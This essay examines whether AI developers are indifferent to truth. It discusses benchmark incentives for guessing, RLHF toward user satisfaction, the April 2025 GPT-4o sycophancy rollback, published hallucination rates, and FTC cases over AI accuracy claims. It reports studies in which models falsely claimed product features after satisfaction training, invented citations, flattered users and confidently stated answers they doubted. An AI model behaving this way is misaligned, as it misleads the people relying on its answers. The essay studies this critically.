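If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns zero, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of three points, that threshold is 75 percent, and a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

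In their *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, but the reported scores imply that the share it answered wrongly fell much further, from about 44 to 14 percent. A developer that chose between the two versions by accuracy alone would keep the one that makes about three times as many errors.

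Telling the models in the question that an error carried a three-point penalty did not solve the problem. Without the remedy, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Outsiders run many of the benchmarks, and a developer that teaches its model to admit ignorance may fall behind rivals that don't. This could lead a whole industry to produce models that guess, even if every developer would prefer honest ones. But competition only partly excuses developers. A newspaper that prints rumours because its rivals do is still choosing what to print on grounds other than truth. A developer also sets its own training rewards and can choose between versions of a model by any measure it likes. OpenAI itself describes penalizing confident errors more than uncertainty as "a straightforward fix", although it adds that the main benchmarks need to change too.

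### A reward that ignores truth

*The Polite Liar* makes the case against RLHF in its strongest form. An assistant with no access to shipping records may still tell you that your parcel will arrive in three to five business days. The paper argues that raters prefer such replies to an admission of ignorance, so the reward model scores them higher. In the paper's phrase, truth "carries no gradient," meaning that making an answer truer does not raise its score, so training does not push the model toward truer answers.

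None of this requires anyone to be indifferent to the truth. The raters may honestly choose the answers that seem most helpful, and the engineer may faithfully fit the reward model to their choices. Their manager may be glad that customers are happier. All of them might be dismayed to learn that the assistant had made up the delivery date.

But the paper goes too far in claiming that human preferences do not encode truth at all. Raters can reject falsehoods they recognize, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and similar methods reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. RLHF probably rewards accuracy as far as raters can judge it. That would not help the widow much, since few raters know the pension rules.

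On the accounts of French and of List and Pettit, a reward of this kind could help make the firm itself indifferent to truth, as the release form with only two questions did. But the reward is only one of the firm's procedures. A newspaper that pays its reporters by the word rewards length, but it is not indifferent to truth if it also employs fact-checkers who strike out false paragraphs. The critic therefore also has to look at what the firm does between training and release.

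*The Polite Liar* also warns about calibration as evidence that a developer might offer in its defence. Suppose a model gives each of fifty answers a 70 percent chance of being right, and 35 of them are right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it states all fifty answers as fact, customers who trust it will be wrong about fifteen of them and will have had no warning.

### Training a model to please

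*Machine Bullshit* tests what happens when researchers train a model towards user satisfaction. Its main measure, the Bullshit Index, compares what a model claims with what it "believes". The researchers estimate the belief by giving the model a multiple-choice question about the statement and reading off the probability it assigns to "true". The index is:

index = 1 − |r|

r = [(average belief when it claims "true" − average belief when it claims "false") ÷ standard deviation of its beliefs] × √(q × (1 − q))

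Here r is a correlation between beliefs and claims, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely statements and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the two unlikely statements and denies the others, r is about −0.99, but the index is still about 0.01, because a systematic liar keeps track of the truth. If it asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, r is zero and the index is 1. The index therefore reproduces Frankfurt's contrast between the liar and the bullshitter rather well. But it is undefined for a model that asserts every statement, which an extreme bullshitter might do.

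The main experiment simulated an online shop where the assistant could see product details but the customer could see only prices. The researchers used 3,600 scenarios in which the customer wanted a particular feature. The cheapest product had the feature in a third of the scenarios and lacked it in another third, and in the rest the assistant had no information on whether the product had it. The researchers compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows the share of scenarios in which Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature.

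| Status of the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The results for Llama-2-7b were similar, and the Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The researchers found that the training had mostly weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims, rather than making its beliefs less accurate. In one example, a customer asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. Before the training, the assistant replied that the shop's information did not specify the screen type for two of them. Afterwards, it said that those two could offer "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors". More than 80 percent of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

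This is good evidence that a reward for satisfaction can make a model's claims depend less on the truth, but it is weaker evidence about any particular company. The models were small, and the researchers chose a reward that they suspected would cause trouble. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the forms of misleading language they looked for increased by only about 8 to 10 percent. An AI judge identified this language, and human raters agreed with one another only slightly about what counted. The results for commercial models also seem to contain a misprint. The paper reports a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini, but under its formula that correlation gives an index of 0.52. A correlation of −0.048 would give 0.952.

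The RLHF models came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (2025), which also tested another reward. Before rating an answer, evaluators saw a simulation of what would later happen to the user, so their ratings could reflect, for example, that a customer had bought a television without the screen she wanted. Models trained this way served users much better than those trained by standard RLHF, and satisfaction remained high. So by January 2025, researchers knew of a better reward for tasks like these. It takes more work because someone has to simulate the consequences, and *RLHS* warns that complex situations would need more elaborate simulations.

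Evidence about released models is harder to interpret. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 percent in versions that had only been pretrained and 56.7 percent in versions that developers had trained further. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the further-trained versions but not in the original three pretrained ones. Naboulsi also built a program that scored citations on surface features alone, without checking whether the sources existed. It gave the further-trained versions' answers the higher score 86 percent of the time, because they cited more.

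We would expect all this if developers had rewarded the appearance of scholarship, but Naboulsi concludes only that such rewards are "possibly, but not proven" the cause. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they cannot supply. Naboulsi's preregistered prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting also failed.

### What developers do about false answers

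The critics leave out what developers do to reduce their models' errors. Search tools reduce hallucinations, though Kalai and colleagues point out that a model is still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. OpenAI reports that on one test its o4-mini model answered almost every question, getting 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 percent of the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. OpenAI released the newer model although it was slightly less accurate, which would be odd if the company cared only about accuracy leaderboards.

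But it has not moved steadily in that direction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days after the *Nature* article appeared. The website Live in the Future reports that the model achieved a record 57 percent accuracy on a knowledge benchmark, but gave confident wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions beyond its knowledge.

Even a small model can decline to answer when it lacks the information. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbes and gave them the option to answer "NA". The rate of false answers ranged from 0.5 percent for gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 92 percent for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small Meta model. The test was narrow, and declining is easier when the question offers it as an option. Still, the result suggests that the way a developer builds and trains a model has a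 considerable effect on how often it gives false answers, whatever its size.

Some developers also publish rules on honesty. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, published in January 2026, that includes such rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how models should behave. The Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to refuse rather than lie when protecting confidential instructions, and permits untruth only as a last resort.

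*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Do not lie" in the February 2025 version as a user-level rule but "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which context can override more easily. The rule against confident guessing, the one that would have helped the widow, was therefore the weaker of the two.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to test how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and between 84 and 87 percent for two later models. These figures cover the whole document, not just honesty, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Still, a company that tests its models against a published rule gives outsiders a way to embarrass it, which a statement of values alone does not. The results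 would be better evidence that OpenAI cares about truth if we knew that poor scores on honesty had led it to change its training.

A developer that wants to reduce false answers may also have trouble measuring them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-examined 14 methods from hallucination research and found that they mostly detect expressions of uncertainty rather than confident errors. Only 35 percent of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident error. A developer that trained a model to lower its score on such a measure might teach it to stop saying "I don't know", even if the developer wanted fewer false answers.

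### When there was a better target

A developer's choice of training target is almost no evidence of its attitude if nobody knows a better target. This is roughly true of pretraining, because developers have no comparable body of text with every falsehood marked. We also cannot blame a developer for failing to build a model that is always right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs, though OpenAI replies that a model can always abstain. Not knowing of a better target is a better excuse for a developer that looked for one than for a developer that never considered whether one existed.

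If a developer knows of a better target but using it has drawbacks, its choice shows how much it is willing to give up for truth. The remedy in the *Nature* article requires a model to produce two answers and compare them, which takes more computing. It also reduced GPT-5's correct answers by seven per hundred questions, and some users would have wanted the lost answers. A firm might reasonably accept these drawbacks for questions about pensions but not for film trivia. The critic's case is stronger if the firm rejects the remedy for every use, or if it readily accepts similar drawbacks to give the assistant a friendlier tone.

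The pension firm's monthly adjustment looks worse, because a better target is obvious and would take little work to use. An employee with a copy of the pension rules could check a sample of the most popular answers in an afternoon, and the firm could stop rewarding the false ones. Suppose someone proposes this and the managers decline because customer ratings are already high. They might still have a good defense if another program checks every reply against the current rules before the customer sees it. Without such a check, the managers are rewarding the assistant for saying whatever customers like to hear, whether or not it is true.

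## What do known error rates and release decisions show?

A company can test an assistant before deciding whether to release it. Suppose the assistant has a 1 percent error rate in tests and will answer 500 million factual questions a day. The company can expect about five million false answers a day, but it does not know in advance what people will ask or which answers will be wrong.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons argues that going ahead with merely statistical knowledge that harm will occur is usually much less culpable than knowingly harming a particular person. The head of a construction company can be almost certain that enough building work will eventually kill somebody, but we do not judge her as we would judge a lorry driver who sees a man in the road and keeps going. Simons is writing mainly about physical harm, but his argument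 offers a possible reply to critics who say that a company that foresees five million falsehoods and carries on obviously does not care about truth.

Part of the explanation is that anyone who takes a small risk of error often enough will almost certainly make errors. A librarian who answers 100 questions a day, also with an error rate of 1 percent, will give about 8,800 false answers over forty years. She could calculate this on her first day, and it would be absurd to conclude that she is indifferent to truth. Five million such librarians would match the company's output and make as many mistakes, and they might all care about getting things right.

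A company's size does affect how much we can expect it to do, though. Suppose some research would cut the error rate from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. That would spare the large company's customers 500,000 false answers a day, while a firm that answers 500 questions a day would prevent one every two days. If the research costs both companies the same, only the small firm can plausibly say that it isn't worth the money.

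Makers of cars and vaccines also have statistical knowledge. A carmaker knows that people will die in its cars, and the maker of a common vaccine may know that roughly one dose in a million will cause a severe allergic reaction. We don't infer that they care nothing for their customers, because the products do a great deal of good and the makers usually work to reduce the harm, with crash tests and recalls or with instructions to watch patients after the injection. But an AI system's false answers are seldom obvious to the people who receive them. Unlike a patient having an allergic reaction, the widow who reads that she can draw the pension at 55 can't tell that something is wrong, and the firm may never hear about it. Whether a company looks for such errors is therefore evidence of whether it cares if its system's answers are true.

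The preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965, is a closer comparison because it concerns truth rather than harm. An author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that some are surely mistaken, and nobody thinks her insincere. But she has checked each statement as well as she could, whereas the AI company has not seen the answers its system will give. To be considered sincere in the same way, the company has to point to the care it took over the system.

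### What an error rate counts

Published error rates vary widely, partly because testers count different things. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI found that 0.8 percent of the claims from an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, were incorrect, but that 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be true because one response usually makes several claims. If each of seven claims has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5 percent. A manager who mistook the lower figure for the share of faulty responses would expect 4 million faulty responses out of 500 million, instead of 29 million.

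Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* independently tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12 percent wrong.

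The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57 percent. A critic could therefore say the model is wrong 57 percent of the time, and a salesman could say 12 percent, from the same results.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, so it answered at most 4 percent of all the questions incorrectly. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8 percent. A model can do well on this measure without answering many questions correctly, as long as it declines to answer those it would get wrong. The pension firm might reasonably prefer such a model to one with a higher net score. The net score deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected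 score whenever the guess is more likely than not to be right, and few people would want to be told their pension age by a model that guesses at those odds.

The questions are hard, and version 1.1 left out those that had become too easy, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. They do show how quickly models have improved. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Some errors that were hard to avoid in 2025 are therefore avoidable now, and a company that still makes them can no longer use that difficulty as an excuse.

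PersonQA is an older test in which models answer factual questions about people. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports a hallucination rate of around 33 percent for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, and a higher rate for its smaller o4-mini. According to the article, OpenAI did not publish PersonQA results for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. A company can have good reasons to retire a test, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to see whether a known fault has improved.

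Developers also report error rates in system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI checked whether the new model made any error in these conversations, and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. The new model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher on this test than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations especially likely to produce errors.

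Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The card is good evidence that OpenAI looks for false answers, but it would not help anyone estimate how many ChatGPT gives in a day. OpenAI could make a much better estimate because it has the conversations.

### Errors a developer can predict

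The company with five million false answers could not name any of them in advance, but developers can sometimes predict some of theirs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16.

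| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

These are also not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with pensions. People working without a calculator or the internet got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try.

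The distribution of the errors is more relevant to statistical knowledge. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have answered a question correctly 16 times in a row only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4 percent of the time because it failed mostly on the same few questions. With four tries at each question, its chance of getting at least one right was 97.9 percent, barely higher than the 97.8 percent with one try. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

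A developer that asks its system a question six times and gets the same false answer each time can fairly confidently predict the seventh. It doesn't know who will receive that answer, but it knows what the falsehood will be, so it can no longer claim that its knowledge was only statistical. When an error appears only sometimes, the developer can't predict which customer will get it, but it can compare two of the system's answers to the same question, as in the remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested.

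Sometimes a system contains information about how doubtful a particular answer is. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If that description is right, something in the model indicated that the answer was doubtful, but the customer saw no sign of it. Before the report, Anthropic could perhaps have said that it didn't know this was happening. After it, the natural question is what Anthropic did to make the model express such doubts.

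### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its release decisions in unusual detail. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging them to act on impulse. A sycophantic assistant agrees with users whether or not they are right, although sycophancy is not the same as getting facts wrong.

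OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest account of the update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, as they did with every new version, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

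OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

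OpenAI wrote "We fell short" in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, which also mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A copy on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), includes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In the longer account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or came only from testers' impressions. It also said it would test for sycophancy, pay more attention to hands-on testing, and explain each update's known limitations. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

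The decision to launch is not very strong evidence of indifference. The testers' warning was vague, and a company that held back every update that felt slightly off to somebody would release very little. OpenAI's account of its normal practice is stronger evidence. The company wrote that, at the time, it used its evaluations of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress" than to block a launch directly. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. So OpenAI had a regular process for stopping a release over certain dangers, but apparently no equally regular process for stopping one over false answers. By the counterfactual test, this suggests that a moderately higher error rate would not have changed the decision. It does not suggest that OpenAI was wholly indifferent, since the company also listed correctness among the things it rewarded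 in training, and a disastrous result might still have stopped the launch.

The rollback is better evidence in OpenAI's favour than the apology. The company withdrew the update three days after finishing its release and publicly explained why. It may have acted from fear of bad publicity, but that is compatible with caring about the truth, just as a pharmacist who labels bottles correctly for fear of lawsuits still cares what is in them. A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and withdrew it after watching how people used it and what they said about it. This shows that the company pays attention to its users, but it is less clear that it would have reacted as quickly to a falsehood that everyone enjoyed.

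Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether OpenAI kept its promise about hallucinations. The GPT-6 Astra card, published sixteen months later, describes alignment tests that could block the model's use inside the company. Its section on hallucinations reports an improvement but gives no error rate that would have stopped the launch. OpenAI may well have set such a limit internally.

### Signs of indifference

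A company that forgoes a cheap remedy for false answers gives some evidence that it does not care about them. One possible remedy is to let a model reason for longer before it answers, which takes more computing. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast Google model, answered correctly on all 16 tries 8.0 percent of the time with reasoning off and 44.7 percent of the time at the high setting. The low setting achieved 78 percent of that gain. A firm that knew this and still turned reasoning off to save a fraction of a penny per answer would have trouble showing that it valued accuracy much.

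But the same remedy may do almost nothing for other errors. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning, its score rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on questions about images. So the critic has to show both that a remedy was cheap and that it would have worked on the errors in question.

If managers override a warning, the evidence against them depends on how specific the warning was. Suppose an actuary at the pension firm writes that the assistant is using an old pension age for widows, and attaches twenty examples. If the product manager replies that the launch date can't move, she has shown fairly clearly that she puts the date ahead of correct answers. If she replies that a correction will be ready before the first customer logs on, she has considered whether the answers are true, even if she turns out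 to be wrong about the correction.

A failure to measure errors is more ambiguous. A small firm may not know how to test a language model, and nobody can test for a fault they haven't thought of. OpenAI had thought of sycophancy, so the lack of a launch test for it looks worse, though the company says related research had not yet become part of its launch process. The pension firm would have less excuse for not testing at all, because it can compare the answers with the pension rules.

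The critic has a stronger case if a company hears about a false answer and does nothing. Once the widow has complained, the firm knows about a particular falsehood, and correcting it may take minutes. OpenAI's test of whether Astra repeats errors that users reported in older models is a good example of the opposite, though it would be a better one if we knew what happens when a model fails.

### Signs of concern

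Delaying or withdrawing a product costs money, so it is harder to do just for show, but the reason still matters. If the pension firm postpones its launch because the payment system is broken, the delay is not evidence of the firm's attitude to truth, even if the assistant's answers improve in the meantime.

Training a model to express uncertainty also reduces how many right answers it gives. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of part of an Anthropic system card, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model answered "Unsure" to 55.2 percent of the questions on a multilingual test of obscure facts and gave wrong answers to 12.1 percent.

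Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. This is not enough to conclude that Anthropic had come to care less about truth, since the drop is small and users do want answers. But the additional right and wrong answers don't always go to the same people, so a developer that makes such a change should be able to justify it.

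A firm can also limit what its product does where mistakes would be serious. The pension firm might let the assistant explain what an annuity is but prevent it from stating any customer's pension age. If the restriction works, it is good evidence of concern for truth. Telling customers not to rely on the assistant for pension decisions is much weaker evidence, because they came for help with those decisions.

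A company can show signs of both kinds, for instance by spending heavily on testing a model before launch and then ignoring complaints for months.

### What a published error rate proves

A company that publishes its error rate cannot later claim that it did not know about the errors. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so publication helps anyone who wants to accuse the company of it. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody measure the rate.

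Yet publication also suggests concern, because a company that didn't care about errors would have less reason to find them and tell everyone. Suppose we initially think that half of all AI companies are indifferent to truth, and that 20 percent of the indifferent ones publish their error rates, compared with 60 percent of the others. If we then learn that a company publishes its rate, the probability that it is indifferent falls from 50 percent to:

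(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25 percent

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact values. Publication proves that the company knows its error rate and makes indifference less likely, without ruling it out. If the law required every company to publish, publication would still prove knowledge, but the probability of indifference would stay at 50 percent.

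Publication is also stronger evidence of concern for truth when the findings are unflattering. A flattering figure may be just advertising. Fortune reports that some experts suspect AI companies of "benchmaxxing", which includes rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. By contrast, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", a finding that a company would be unlikely to publish as marketing.

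If the pension firm published its rate of forty false answers in a thousand, we might think well of it for being frank. But if it published the same figure every year for five years and never spent anything on reducing it, we would start to think that it was honest about its errors but didn't care much whether it made them.

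## What do marketing claims and disclaimers show?

Suppose the pension firm's advertisement promises "expert pension answers you can rely on". Nobody at the firm chose the words that told the widow she could draw the pension at 55, but a copywriter drafted this line, a manager approved it, and the firm printed it under its own name. A critic who calls the line a lie, or bullshit, doesn't have to settle whether a program can speak for a company, because people with the authority to speak for the firm did so.

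This makes an advertisement easier to interpret than an answer from the assistant, but it is more direct evidence of whether the firm cares about the truth of its claims about the product than of whether it cares about the truth of the answers. A marketing department can exaggerate the work of engineers who check every figure, and a firm that never tested its assistant could honestly advertise it as an untested experiment. An advertisement is most informative about the firm's attitude to the answers when it makes a claim that nobody could honestly make without first finding out how good the answers were.

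### What the firm pretends to be doing

Hard bullshit is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims. A firm can produce it by misrepresenting what its product is for or how far customers can rely on it.

Suppose the firm's brochure claims that 98 percent of the assistant's answers are correct, when the test found 96 percent. If the marketing manager has read the test report, she is lying. If she chose 98 because a rival advertises 97, and never asked for the report, she is bullshitting, even if the true figure were 98. She is also misleading customers about where the figure came from, because a percentage implies a measurement.

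The firm might instead say that it designed the assistant "to get your pension right", although each month it adjusts the assistant to favor whatever answers customers like best. That claim misrepresents the product's aim. A firm doesn't have to announce all its motives, though. Leaving one out misleads customers only when it competes with the advertised aim. Customers can guess that the firm also wants to spend less on telephone staff, and it can do that while giving correct answers.

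The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used similar reasoning in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) explains that the FTC starts from the idea that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer they can within technical limits. A company that deliberately steers its system away from a correct answer without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. The proposed statement does not target hallucinations that result from technical limits.

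The proposal has a political purpose. It followed an executive order about state AI laws, and one of its examples is a company that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in a factual answer. But its reasoning seems to apply equally to a developer that quietly trains its model to flatter people. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the policy would make the FTC an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough. This objection still has some force even if the FTC only wants companies to describe their own aims honestly, because to show that a company steered its model away from the correct answer, the agency would often have to decide what the correct answer was.

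### Vague praise and checkable claims

If the firm calls its assistant "your brilliant pension companion", no test could prove the description wrong. Lawyers call such praise puffery and generally assume that customers don't take it literally. A claim such as "Correct on 960 of 1,000 test questions" is different because someone can ask to see the test. In comments on the FTC's proposal, Sayyed (2026) treats cases about "express, falsifiable" claims as settled.

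The law is better at catching liars than bullshitters. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator makes no claim that a regulator could test, and a company that didn't care about truth would benefit from doing the same. So we can't infer that a firm cares about accuracy just because its advertisements contain no false figures.

A slogan can fall between vague praise and a checkable claim. "Robot lawyer", for example, might be a joke or a promise, depending on the text the company puts beside it.

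### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a program that classified text as written by a person or an AI. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy and said it had trained the program on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material.

The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, issued in August 2025, alleges that the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. According to the FTC, Workado took its accuracy figure from the results for academic text. On other kinds of text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-generated passages.

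When the FTC announced the case, it said the program was 53 percent accurate on general text, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". This was unfair to Workado, because a program that recognizes 53.2 percent of AI-written passages and 95.8 percent of human ones is right 74.5 percent of the time on an even mixture of the two. The accuracy Workado claimed was still far too high.

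If the allegations are true, the 98.3 percent was a real result for the wrong kind of text. Perhaps someone misread the students' page, though the less flattering results were also public. The advertisement also claimed that the detector was so good that it would even flag human writing as AI if the writing sounded robotic. That claim is harder to explain as a misreading. Flagging a student's own essay as AI is an error, but the advertisement presented it as a merit. Whoever wrote the claim doesn't seem to have cared much whether the program's verdicts were true.

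The settlement prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the case and report to the FTC. The terms do not include a payment. In the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado neither admits nor denies the allegations.

The FTC alleged that the accuracy claim was false, misleading "or was not substantiated at the time the representation was made". On the last ground, a company can break the law by making a true claim without good evidence for it at the time. This is probably as close as consumer law comes to forbidding bullshit itself. The rule resembles Briciu's definition of bullshit as carelessness about evidence and has the same drawback, since a sincere but badly informed company would also break it.

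### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" demand letters and "Perfectly Valid Legal Documents". These promises made the slogan hard to dismiss as a joke.

The FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay alleges that the company never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. It also alleges that employees had not checked the quality of the documents and advice from most of the legal features, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so. When an assault victim selected "Sue Now", according to the complaint, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident and then for any questions or concerns. Whatever the subscriber wrote, it replied with thanks and a note about editing the profile settings, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Another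 feature supposedly used only a business owner's email address to check the business's website for hundreds of legal violations, which the FTC says it could not do.

DoNotPay's website also displayed a quotation, attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the robot favourably with human lawyers. According to the FTC, the quotation came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site that the newspaper hosts for young people.

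In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan, yet the FTC found it in app stores in November 2023. The broken promise mainly shows how the company treated its promises. It is weaker evidence of indifference to truth than it first appears, because the Bar was investigating whether DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, not whether the slogan was accurate.

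The lack of testing is better evidence. If nobody had examined most of the legal documents, no fault in them, however serious, could have led the company to change its advertisements. Here the advertising is also evidence of the company's attitude to the product's answers, because nobody can honestly call a document "perfectly valid" without having someone qualified look at it.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify customers who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming to perform like a lawyer unless it had reliable evidence. For five years after it last makes a claim covered by the order, DoNotPay must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on the claim. A company that wanted to avoid evidence against its claims would be tempted to discard those records.

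DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told SiliconANGLE (2024) that the complaint concerned a few hundred customers, out of millions of people, and services it had discontinued long before.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, supported the case but saw nothing wrong with letting a company "honestly advertise a system that provides something less" than accurate legal advice. His statement appears in the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). On this view, the pension firm may sell an assistant that gets four answers in a hundred wrong, provided the firm doesn't claim the assistant is more accurate than that.

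### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions and drafted clinical notes. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, which is the same number.

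A rate this low is hard to establish. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries (100,000 × ln 20) to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At two minutes each, that would take about 10,000 hours. A product in daily use at several large hospitals might produce enough summaries, but someone qualified would still have to compare them with the patients' records. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". The company might count a wrong dose but not a wrong admission date, and a hospital can't interpret the rate without knowing the company's definition.

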